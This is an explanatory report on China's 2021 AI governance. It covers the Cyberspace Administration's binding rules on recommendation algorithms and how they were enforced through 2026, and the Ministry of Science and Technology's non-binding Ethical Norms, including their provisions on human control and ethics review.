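# China's AI governance in 2021: the Ethical Norms and the rules on recommendation algorithms

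## Who set out to govern AI in China in 2021, and why?

On 27 August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released a draft of binding rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that selects, ranks or filters what people see online. On 25 September an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, guidelines for anyone who manages, develops, sells or uses AI.

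The two documents differ in legal force. The CAC's rules, the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions, became final on 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022. Regulators can warn or fine companies that break them, whereas the Ethical Norms carry no penalties. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes above its English translation that the committee did not specify how the Norms would be enforced. The OECD's international database of AI policies lists the Norms as non-binding.

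### The regulator, the ministry and their instruments

Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, used the example of a music service to explain recommendation algorithms to Schoenmakers (2021) in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*. The service records what a listener has played, finds other people who played the same songs, and suggests something else those people liked. It then registers whether the listener liked the suggestion and adjusts the next one.

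The CAC's definition is much wider. According to the *Translation* (2022) of the final rules by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, it covers algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. An app that tells a courier which order to collect therefore falls under the same rules as one that picks a user's next video.

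The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) dates from 2014. Its main task has always been controlling online content, but it has since taken on cybersecurity and data policy too. It is part of both the Communist Party's bureaucracy and the government's. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals mainly with research and development. Its expert committee on AI governance had seven members in mid-2021, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. They included well-known academics and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, one from each.

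The CAC's document is a departmental rule, which ranks below the laws passed by the National People's Congress and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. This low rank limits the penalties. Creemers told Schoenmakers in September 2021 that a ministry could not set a fine above 30,000 yuan (about $4,600), "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba. The August draft set that maximum, but the final text raised it to 100,000 yuan. Creemers expected the rules to serve as a warning, with heavier penalties to follow once the legislature took up the subject, as had happened with data protection.

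In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reconstructs how such a rule is made. He writes that one bureau within the CAC drafts the first version with help from outside lawyers and engineers, sometimes more than a hundred of them. The bureau sends its text to the rest of the CAC and then to other ministries. The CAC publishes a draft for comment only after these two rounds. It then revises the text, consults the ministries again and issues the final version, often co-signed by other bodies.

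The public had until 26 September 2021 to comment on the recommendation rules. The CAC adopted the revised text at an internal meeting on 16 November, and three other bodies agreed to it: the competition authority (the State Administration for Market Regulation), the police ministry and the ministry for industry and information technology. They probably wanted changes in return. The final text has a separate article against monopolistic conduct, which Sheehan thinks the competition authority asked for, though the August draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), already banned using algorithms for "improper competition".

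### Toutiao and the control of news

The CAC's interest in recommendation algorithms goes back to a dispute over a news app. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform. Its algorithm matched readers with whatever interested them, vulgar or otherwise. Zhang did not think the company should teach its users values, and saw no need for an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded without naming the app, arguing that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

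On three consecutive days in September 2017, the newspaper's website ran articles against recommendation algorithms. The writers complained that vulgar content spread when software replaced editors, that readers ended up in an "information cocoon", and that Toutiao infringed copyright. The last article ended with a call for better regulation.

Regulators penalised ByteDance's apps before they wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned the managers of Toutiao, and two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the Party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which was for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised publicly.

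Some of the complaints had substance, since Toutiao carried deceptive medical advertisements, for instance. But Sheehan argues that the Party's main concern was control over which stories became prominent. It had largely held that control since 1949 and could always find a person to hold responsible for an editorial choice, whereas on Toutiao an algorithm made those choices.

The evidence for this comes largely from the state press. Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" through Chinese newspapers and found that it appeared only occasionally before late 2016, then more often. Many of the later articles were about the risks, and several targeted Toutiao. This is good evidence of when the Party started paying attention, but weaker evidence of its motive. The final rules do fit Sheehan's reading, since they require platforms, for example, to manually intervene in lists of trending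 topics.

The CAC then moved from punishing individual companies towards setting general requirements. In early 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, which drafted standards for news recommendation and a voluntary pledge for companies. In December 2019 the CAC issued broad rules on online content that required platforms to present approved material in their "hot topics" and "top searches". Recommendation systems were a minor part of those rules, and the CAC did not explain what a user's right to choose meant in practice.

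The mandate for fuller rules came in December 2020, when the Party's Central Committee issued an outline of legal and social questions to settle by 2025. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies it as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI). Both were far down a long list, but Sheehan sees their inclusion as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the main regulator for both. He found no sign that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally directed the AI rules.

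### The delivery workers

The article on working conditions in the internet regulator's rules goes back to a magazine story rather than to concern about news. In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publishing house, published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". China then had about six million food delivery workers, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, together held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set delivery times and pay. The story described how riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet those times, and how some died. The reporting drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists.

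The article spread widely. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan with eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Many commentators thought this only shifted the burden to customers. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the competition authority and the CAC, told platforms to set delivery times with a moderate algorithm instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's August draft then included a provision on workers who are assigned tasks by an algorithm.

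The evidence here is more direct than for Toutiao. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to the provision. The government was much less receptive to the workers themselves. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes, and authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021.

### The 2017 plan and the 2019 principles

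The Ethical Norms have a quieter history, with no scandal behind them. They go back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. This was mainly a plan for growth, with the aim of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also contained a timetable for governance. As DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders it, China would have:

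- by 2020, initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas;
- by 2025, an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control the security of AI;
- by 2030, a more comprehensive version of that system.

The State Council wanted the development of AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase that recurs in later Chinese documents.

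MOST's expert committee issued eight governance principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June 2019. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) lists them as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Most are a few sentences of general aims. The "agile governance" principle includes a commitment to keep researching the risks of increasingly advanced AI. Two years later, the committee presented the Ethical Norms as a detailed implementation of these principles and of the 2017 plan.

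Critics were asking for more detail. In June 2021, three months before the Norms appeared, MERICS found a "large gap" in China between broad ethical principles and the standards, laws and company procedures that would put them into practice. Few companies had turned their commitments into procedures. Megvii was one of the few with an ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed members said he had never joined. MERICS acknowledged that other countries had the same gap, but considered it especially wide in China, where the state was both the source of the principles and a major customer for surveillance technology. Several companies that discussed AI ethics also sold such technology to the police.

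### The campaign against the platforms

Both documents appeared during a wider campaign against China's large internet companies. In late 2020 the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, after a defiant speech by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. The competition authority then brought a series of cases against leading platforms. Reuters' *China issues draft guidelines for internet recommendation algorithms* (2021) described the CAC's draft as part of this crackdown, which covered issues from monopolies to consumer privacy.

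In the same weeks, one new data law took effect and another passed, as CSET recorded at the time. The Data Security Law, in force from 1 September 2021, applies to Chinese and foreign companies with a presence in China. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August, and it took effect on 1 November. It sets out broad principles against the mishandling of personal data. The CAC cited both laws as part of the legal basis for its rules.

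Creemers, who called the campaign "The Great Rectification", had heard from Chinese contacts three or four years earlier that the government was holding back for fear of stifling a young industry, and would regulate once the companies were strong enough to bear it. Creemers told Schoenmakers that rivalry between ministries also sped up the campaign, because no ministry wanted to appear idle while another acted, and new rules could bring a regulator more staff and money. This helps explain why so much came out in 2021, but it fits the Ethical Norms less well, since they followed from a timetable set four years earlier.

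A third document brought the two lines of work closer together. The Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms, dated 17 September 2021, are a three-year plan addressed to the provincial offices of the bodies that signed it. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) names nine signatories: the CAC, the Party's Central Propaganda Department, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, public security, and culture and tourism, and the regulators for competition and broadcasting. MOST signed this plan but not the recommendation rules. The signatories undertook to monitor and assess algorithms, grade them by risk, and set up a system for companies to file information about them with the state. Companies were to take primary responsibility for the outcomes of their algorithms and, according to the state news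 agency Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021), to set up ethics reviews.

### Three approaches of unequal weight

*China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) divided Chinese AI governance into three approaches, each backed by a different organization. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote binding rules for online algorithms, with a focus on public opinion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, worked on ways to test and certify "trustworthy" AI systems. It issued its first certificates, for facial recognition, in November 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published ethical principles and encouraged companies and laboratories to supervise themselves through internal review committees. Sheehan's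 article appeared on 4 January 2022, the day the CAC posted its final rules online.

Sheehan thought the CAC had the "clear upper hand" because its approach was the most mature and suited an increasingly interventionist government, and because it had more bureaucratic power than its rivals. MOST's light approach seemed out of step with the move toward intervention. Still, the CAC could not manage alone. It wanted companies to explain how their algorithms worked, and the tools for judging those explanations would probably have to come from CAICT. Many practical problems would also surface first in the ethics committees that MOST was promoting.

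According to Sheehan, the CAC was still the clear leader in July 2023, and MOST had taken a secondary role in the targeted regulations. Sheehan thought MOST might regain influence if regulators turned from online content to the underlying technology.

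## What did the recommendation rules require, and did platforms change?

The CAC's August 2021 draft has 30 articles, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) prints in English and Chinese. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of the video app TikTok, is a useful example of what the articles mean in practice. ByteDance owns both apps, and an algorithm chooses nearly everything users watch on them.

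### Which algorithms the rules cover

Article 2 covers Douyin's personalised recommendation feed, and also its search results, its list of trending topics and any tool it offers for generating images or voices. The draft included "generative or synthetic" algorithms more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Under Article 9, a platform that finds unlabelled generated content must label it before letting it spread further. Sheehan points out, however, that the term "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in the rules.

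The rules apply to "Internet information services", such as social media, online shops and ride-hailing apps, but not to the government's own algorithms. Creemers noted this in *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), comments that DigiChina published on the day the draft was released. Creemers saw the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives consumers and employees some protection against companies but gives citizens no strong, enforceable rights against the state.

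### What Douyin may show

Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the Party's usual terms for approved and uplifting content. Article 11 applies this to the places most people see, such as front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Douyin, for example, must present approved material there, and its staff must be able to intervene by hand. But Article 13 bans platforms from manipulating trending lists or search results to influence public opinion. Together, the articles let staff adjust trending lists for the state's purposes but not for the company's.

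Creemers considered the recommendation rules the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to govern how platforms present and prioritise content. Censorship and propaganda remove and add material, but there is so much content online that how platforms choose what to show users matters far more than it used to.

Article 12 covers the removal of duplicate content (内容去重). DigiChina translates the term as "content de-weighting", which suggests pushing items down a ranking instead. Douyin would have to filter out near-identical clips and space out similar ones, so that a person who watches one cooking video does not get twenty in a row. This partly addresses the "information cocoon" complaint about Toutiao.

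### The ban on addictive algorithms

Article 8 prohibits algorithms that lead users into addiction or high-value spending. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked how Douyin could comply when its algorithm serves one video after another and is optimised to keep people watching.

The draft does not define addiction or set a limit on viewing time, so it could ban Douyin's basic design or very little, depending on how strictly one reads it. Article 16 is somewhat more specific about minors. It requires platforms to develop versions suitable for minors and forbids them to push content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour.

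### What users can control

Douyin must tell users that it recommends content by algorithm, and publish the basic principles, purpose and operation of the system (Article 14). Article 15 then gives users three things:

- an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or a convenient switch to turn recommendations off;
- a way to choose, revise or delete the "user tags" behind their recommendations;
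- a right to an explanation, and to a remedy, where an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests.

Toner doubted that the tags would give users much control. A tag might record that someone likes football, but Douyin also uses data on which videos that person watched and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they click. These data matter at least as much as the tags, and it was unclear how the app could show them all concisely. TikTok already let users download their data, but the download was a spreadsheet with thousands of rows.

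Toner thought the right to an explanation would be hard to enforce because methods for explaining what such algorithms do were immature. Europeans had argued for years over a similar right in their data protection law without settling the matter. That left turning off recommendations as the only realistic option on an app like Douyin, and Toner found it hard to imagine many people doing so, since the recommendations are most of the app's appeal.

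### Workers and prices

Article 17 covers companies that dispatch workers by algorithm. They must protect workers' rights and "establish and perfect" the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, working time and rewards. The article does not set a minimum delivery time or a maximum number of hours.

Article 18 bars companies from using a customer's habits or preferences to impose unreasonable differences in price. In DigiChina's comments, Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute described the practice behind the rule, in which platforms estimated how high a price each customer would tolerate. People with expensive phones or a record of earlier purchases could end up paying more.

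### Filing, assessment and fines

Services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", a term the rules do not define, have further duties. Within 10 working days of launch, the provider must file its name, the type and use of its algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public (Article 20). It must also carry out a security assessment (Article 23). Officials have 30 working days to register a complete filing, and missing material is the only ground for refusal that Article 21 gives.

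The draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan. Creemers traced this limit to a law from 1996, when that sum was worth much more, and expected the cap to rise because the legislature had recently revised the law on administrative penalties.

### What changed in the final text

The final version has 35 articles, and the four agencies that issued it share supervision. Graham Webster lists the main changes in a note above DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), and comparing the two versions shows several more.

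| Subject | August 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Ban in Article 10 | No ban |
| Removing duplicates, spacing out similar items | Duty, with a possible fine | Encouragement only (Article 12) |
| Off switch | Duty, but no fine under these rules | Duty, with a possible fine (Article 17) |
| Explanations | Users may demand one, and a remedy | Platforms must explain and bear liability "according to the law" (Article 17) |
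| Ethics review | No mention | Companies must have a system for it (Article 7) |
| Fake news | No specific article | Ban on generating it; news services need a permit (Article 13) |
| Monopolistic conduct | Brief ban on "improper competition" | Separate article (Article 15) |
| Older users | No specific article | Suitable services and protection from fraud (Article 19) |

The rules gave users an enforceable way to turn off recommendations but dropped the explicit protection against discriminatory tags. The change to Article 12 also weakened the only provision aimed directly at repetitive feeds.

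The rules set fines for only some violations. Regulators can fine a company for using an addictive algorithm, failing to let users turn recommendations off, or failing to file required information about its algorithm. For violations involving workers, prices, minors or the approved content on front pages, Article 32 refers officials to other laws and regulations. A delivery company that sets impossible deadlines therefore faces no fine under the recommendation rules.

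The 100,000 yuan limit applies only where no law or State Council regulation already sets a penalty. Penalties under those laws and regulations can be far heavier. MLex's *China unveils draft e-commerce law revision with 5% turnover fines* (2026) reports a proposal to fine platforms up to 5 percent of turnover for particularly serious violations.

### What companies told the registry

The algorithm registry opened on 1 March 2022, and the CAC published the first 30 filings on 12 August. They came from 24 companies, according to Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, and all the algorithms served consumers. The list included Douyin, and The Star's *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) noted that it also included the shopping app Taobao and the delivery company Meituan. The presence of shopping and delivery services suggests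 that the CAC reads "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" broadly. A filing is only a record and does not amount to official approval, as Pandaily's *Chinese Cyberspace Watchdog Releases Filing List of Information Service Algorithms* explained.

The public can learn very little from these filings. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most consisted of a single page with six short answers. The social media company Weibo, for example, described its trending list roughly as follows:

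(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du said an outsider could essentially have guessed this. The filing did not explain how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or when its staff intervene.

The CAC receives more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du studied the screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that companies must:

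- name every data set, open-source or their own, that they used to train the algorithm, and give its source;
- state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information;
- upload a security self-assessment, which stays confidential.

The manual does not show what the self-assessment must contain, so it could be thorough or cursory.

Some reports at the time suggested that companies might have handed over their software. Zhang (2022), in *Alibaba, ByteDance share 'prized algorithms' with Beijing for first time*, wrote that the public list contained no code but that it was unclear how much regulators had received. Sheehan and Du concluded that the filings did not appear to give the government direct access to algorithms or code. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to use what it received. In one meeting, ByteDance staff reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified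 language to explain their technology to officials.

Sheehan and Du still saw some value in the registry, because it showed officials roughly which algorithms mattered and gave them a basis for asking more later. They compared it with China's early internet controls, which many observers had called futile before the government gradually tightened them.

The large filing totals that the CAC now publishes cover generative AI services, not recommendation algorithms. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that 988 of these services had registered by 30 June 2026, under separate rules from 2023.

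### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

On 12 November 2024 the four agencies that issued the recommendation rules ordered a campaign against "typical problems" with platform algorithms, which ran until 14 February 2025. Companies had to inspect and correct themselves by the end of December. Officials checked the results in January and assessed them in more depth in February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*.

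The targets were close to the concerns of 2021: repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, the treatment of gig workers, price discrimination against regular customers, and poor protection of users. Cai's *清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide for companies on the website of the law firm Guantao, describes the official checklist. To deal with information cocoons and addiction, platforms had to examine how users choose their interests, how they themselves manage user tags, and whether their measures against addiction work. The checklist was more detailed than Article 8, but it still relied on companies to examine themselves first.

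Delivery and other services received particular attention. In 2025 the official trade union federation held "algorithm negotiations" with 15 platform companies, according to Deep News' *Algorithm Negotiations Safeguard Safety and Fairness for Gig Workers* (2025). In the article's main example, a lorry driver cancelled an order after finding that the cargo was fireworks, and the platform's automated system cleared the driver of fault. This one favourable case does not show how drivers generally fare.

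In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reported that the CAC then called in 19 platforms and told them to fix the problems on the list. By May, according to the CAC, 14 major platforms had introduced 63 improvements and made 139 commitments. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reported that Meituan announced 13 new measures, including changes to how it handles late deliveries and allocates orders.

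Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) sets out what the CAC says changed:

- Platforms allowed more flexible delivery times and largely stopped fining riders for lateness.
- Several major platforms promised not to allocate orders by a worker's gender, age or past record of accepting orders.
- Platforms promised not to charge people different prices for the same purchase on the basis of their browsing history, spending record or ability to pay.

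If platforms have ended most lateness fines as widely as the CAC claims, the change is substantial, because in 2020 riders were taking dangerous risks to meet deadlines. The other two items are promises. All of this information comes from the regulator and the companies, and the number of measures does not show whether riders now work more safely or earn more. The CAC acknowledged that some platforms had corrected problems selectively or were waiting for competitors to move first.

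It is also hard to credit the 2021 rules alone for the main changes to delivery, which came four years after the rules took effect and only after the campaign and the negative list.

### Evidence from outside the regulator

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, studied ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu. They found ride-hailing drivers commonly "nurture" their accounts, working in ways that keep up their standing with the platform's algorithm. The drivers' income did not keep pace with the work they did. The researchers describe a gap between official policy and what platforms do, and call for more transparent algorithms.

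The study is independent of the CAC, but it is a limited test of the rules. Its authors work in university departments of Marxism and start from a theory of how platforms control labour. They compare cities and types of driver, not conditions before and after the rules. The interviews may also predate the promises of May 2026, one of which, on past records of accepting orders, directly concerns the behaviour they describe.

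The labour ministry evidently thinks the existing protections are insufficient. On 8 October 2026 it published draft regulations for gig workers. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, platforms would have to explain the basic workings of their algorithms to workers, and a person would have to review any decision to ban an account or stop giving someone work. The 2021 rules already required platforms to publish how their algorithms work in general terms, but did not require human review.

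The strongest criticism on addiction comes from Chinese state media. *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026), published in the official magazine *Beijing Review*, collects two newspaper commentaries on ByteDance. According to one, users spend an average of 150 minutes a day on ByteDance's short-drama app, Hongguo. In July 2026 ByteDance accounted for more than 40 percent of the time people spent on China's top 50 platforms and apps, up 7.3 percentage points in a year.

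The commentators, like Toner, see a conflict between the ban on addictive algorithms and products that reward companies for the time users spend on them, although long viewing times do not prove addiction and a company can also gain users' time by making a better product. Pan Gaofeng of the *Xinmin Evening News* wrote of a gap between "rules on paper and products in practice", and asked whether platforms could put the off switch on the first screen and turn autoplay off by default. His question suggests that the switch is not easy to find on at least some apps, which would discourage even people who want to use it.

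Hongguo stopped giving viewers credits for watching and introduced reminders to rest. Jin Taiyan, writing for the *People's Daily* website, called this one case rather than a shift across the industry, and asked for uniform rules whose effects regulators could verify.

### Are the rules still in force?

Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a legal overview published in April 2026 by the law firm Han Kun, still lists the recommendation rules among the regulations that companies must follow, with their original start date of March 2022. Some of their content may soon appear in a higher-ranking regulation. In July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the Internet Information Services Measures, a State Council regulation that the recommendation rules cite as part of their legal basis. The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes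 unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) summarises a new section on "intelligent information services". Under this section, platforms could not force people to use such services, or use algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision. The section also calls for better protection of platform workers. As a State Council regulation, the revised Measures could set heavier penalties for breaching these duties than the CAC could in 2021.

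On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced the original filing system with a single one for algorithms, generative AI, synthetic media and blockchain services, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

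## What did the Ethical Norms ask, and did they bind anyone?

The Ethical Norms have 25 articles. Article 3 sets out six basic norms for all work on AI, and Articles 5 to 22 add 18 specific ones: five for management, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use. The other articles cover purpose, scope and implementation.

The Norms define work on AI broadly. "Management" includes writing policies, regulations and technical standards, and "use" includes buying and consuming AI products. The Norms therefore cover officials as well as companies, unlike the recommendation rules. Article 7 forbids the improper use of power against the rights of people and organisations, but the Norms contain no complaints procedure.

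### The six basic norms

1. Advance human well-being. People working on AI should put the public interest first, respect human rights and follow national or regional ethics.
2. Promote fairness and justice. Society as a whole should share the benefits of AI, and providers should offer vulnerable groups an alternative where they need one.
3. Protect privacy and security. Individuals should know how others use their personal information and be able to consent to it.
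4. Ensure controllability and trustworthiness.
5. Strengthen accountability. Humans bear the final responsibility, and nobody should evade an investigation.
6. Improve ethical literacy. People should learn about AI ethics, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

Controllability and trustworthiness is the basic norm closest to AI safety. In full, it calls for humans to have:

- full power to make their own decisions;
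- the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides;
- the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- the right to halt an AI system at any time.

It then adds a general demand that AI always remain under human control.

The committee did not specify who may exercise these rights. The Chinese text refers to 人类 (humanity), not to users or operators. This matters most for the right to halt a system, because anyone can close a chatbot, but only the company that runs it, or someone with power over that company, can shut down the model behind it.

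Two later articles make the rights to refuse and withdraw easier to exercise. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode (Article 16). People who use AI should respect others' right not to use it (Article 19).

### The specific norms on risk and safety

Under Article 8, those who manage AI should study its potential risks, monitor them systematically and set up an early warning mechanism. They should also use "bottom-line thinking", a Party expression for preparing for the worst case.

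Under Article 10, on self-discipline in research, developers should build ethics into every stage of their work, review that work themselves and refrain from research that violates ethics. The committee gave no examples of such research.

Under Article 12, developers should make algorithms more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and make systems better at withstanding interference. They should "gradually" make it possible to verify, audit, supervise, trace and predict what a system does. The word "gradually" is realistic, since researchers could not fully explain large neural networks in 2021, but it also leaves developers without a deadline.

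Article 17 is the most practical of these. Suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, respond to users' reports and guard against systemic failures. They should also be ready at any time to help others intervene lawfully in a system. The right to halt a system is thus partly matched by preparations expected of the company.

None of these articles contains a threshold, a test or a date. A company could meet Article 17 with a well-rehearsed shutdown plan or with a short one that nobody reads, and an outsider could not use the Norms to tell the difference.

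### Where the English translations differ

English readers may come across two different translations, CSET's and the one in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies, and its entry reproduces a third party's translation. Comparing the translations with MOST's Chinese text settles three points.

| Chinese | English versions | Closer meaning |
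|---|---|---|
| 中止 (Article 3) | "terminate" (CSET), "suspend" (AGORA) | Halt or suspend |
| 人类控制 (Article 3) | "human control" (CSET), "meaningful human control" (AGORA) | Human control |
| 自我审查 (Article 10) | "self-censorship" (AGORA) | Self-review |

"Terminate" would be 终止, which is pronounced the same as 中止 ("suspend") but has a different first character. CSET's translation therefore makes the right sound more final than it is. A right to suspend a system lets people stop it when something goes wrong, but does not imply a right to shut it down permanently.

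In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" usually means that a person must have real influence over a decision and not just approve it. The Norms may well be compatible with that idea, but the committee did not write it into the Chinese text, which has no word for "meaningful".

"Self-censorship" is the most misleading of the three. The Chinese phrase can mean that in other contexts, but Article 10 is about researchers checking their own projects, and Article 13 uses the same word, 审查, for ethics review. A reader who relied on AGORA alone could conclude that the committee had told scientists to censor themselves.

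### The legal status of the Norms

Under Article 25, the Norms took effect on the day the committee published them, so AGORA is wrong to list them as proposed and not yet enacted. The label is also inconsistent with AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which lists the same committee's earlier principles as enacted, although those are no more binding.

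The Norms are final but not binding. The committee is responsible for explaining them and guiding their implementation (Article 23), and ministries, companies and universities "may" write more specific norms (Article 24). Even the strongly worded articles, such as Article 20's ban on endangering national security, have no legal force of their own. If conduct that violates the Norms is also illegal, such as stealing personal data, the authorities would have to punish it under the relevant law.

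Sheehan compared MOST's approach to that of UNESCO and the OECD, which publish AI principles and encourage countries and companies to adopt them.

At least one local government has since given the Norms a more official role. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued guidelines on ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, which cite the Norms as part of their basis. The bureau also copied the Norms' definition of AI activities, without narrowing it, into its list of work that needs an ethics review. Read literally, the list would require a review before someone in Chongqing bought or used an AI product. The bureau almost certainly didn't intend this, and it describes the guidelines as general guidance.

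### From the 2021 draft to the 2023 measures

The duty to set up ethics committees came from a separate project of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which covered all of science and had begun two months before the Norms. MOST's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), a draft of 28 July, told organisations in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI to establish committees. It also proposed heavy punishments for individuals, including permanent bans from government-funded projects and from the relevant research.

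The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, which both outrank any ministry, issued the final version in March 2022. *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) kept the duty to establish committees but removed the permanent bans. Offenders could still lose their funding, awards and professional certifications, and be temporarily excluded from government-funded research. The two offices also called for a list of high-risk research and for turning important ethical norms into law.

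The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies later issued detailed procedures in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. An ethics review committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. Seven kinds of research need a second review by outside experts. Three of them concern AI, and the others include altering the genes of human embryos and clinical studies of invasive brain implants.

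Under the measures, AI researchers submit a plan and a committee decides whether the work may begin, as is already common in medicine. This is much stricter than the self-discipline in Article 10 of the Norms.

### The AI ethics review measures of 2026

On 20 March 2026 ten departments issued a version specifically for AI, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*. The industry ministry announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The industry ministry led the ten departments, which included MOST and the CAC. MOST still coordinates supervision of science ethics in general, but the industry ministry is now responsible for AI ethics (Article 29).

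The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may endanger human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which contains a full English translation, concluded that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), written for European standards bodies, gives a similar account.

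Article 9 of the Chinese text refers back to the 2023 measures, which require an organisation working on AI to have a committee only if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Neither set of measures defines those areas. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee is not able to review a project, can send the project to an outside service centre.

Suppose a company wants to develop a system that controls hospital equipment without waiting for a doctor. The project leader submits the design, data sources, test methods, a risk assessment and an emergency plan to the committee. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes and a new review, or reject it. It can extend this period in complicated cases. The project leader has three working days to appeal. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish within 72 hours.

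This project would also need a second review by outside experts, because it falls into one of three categories:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

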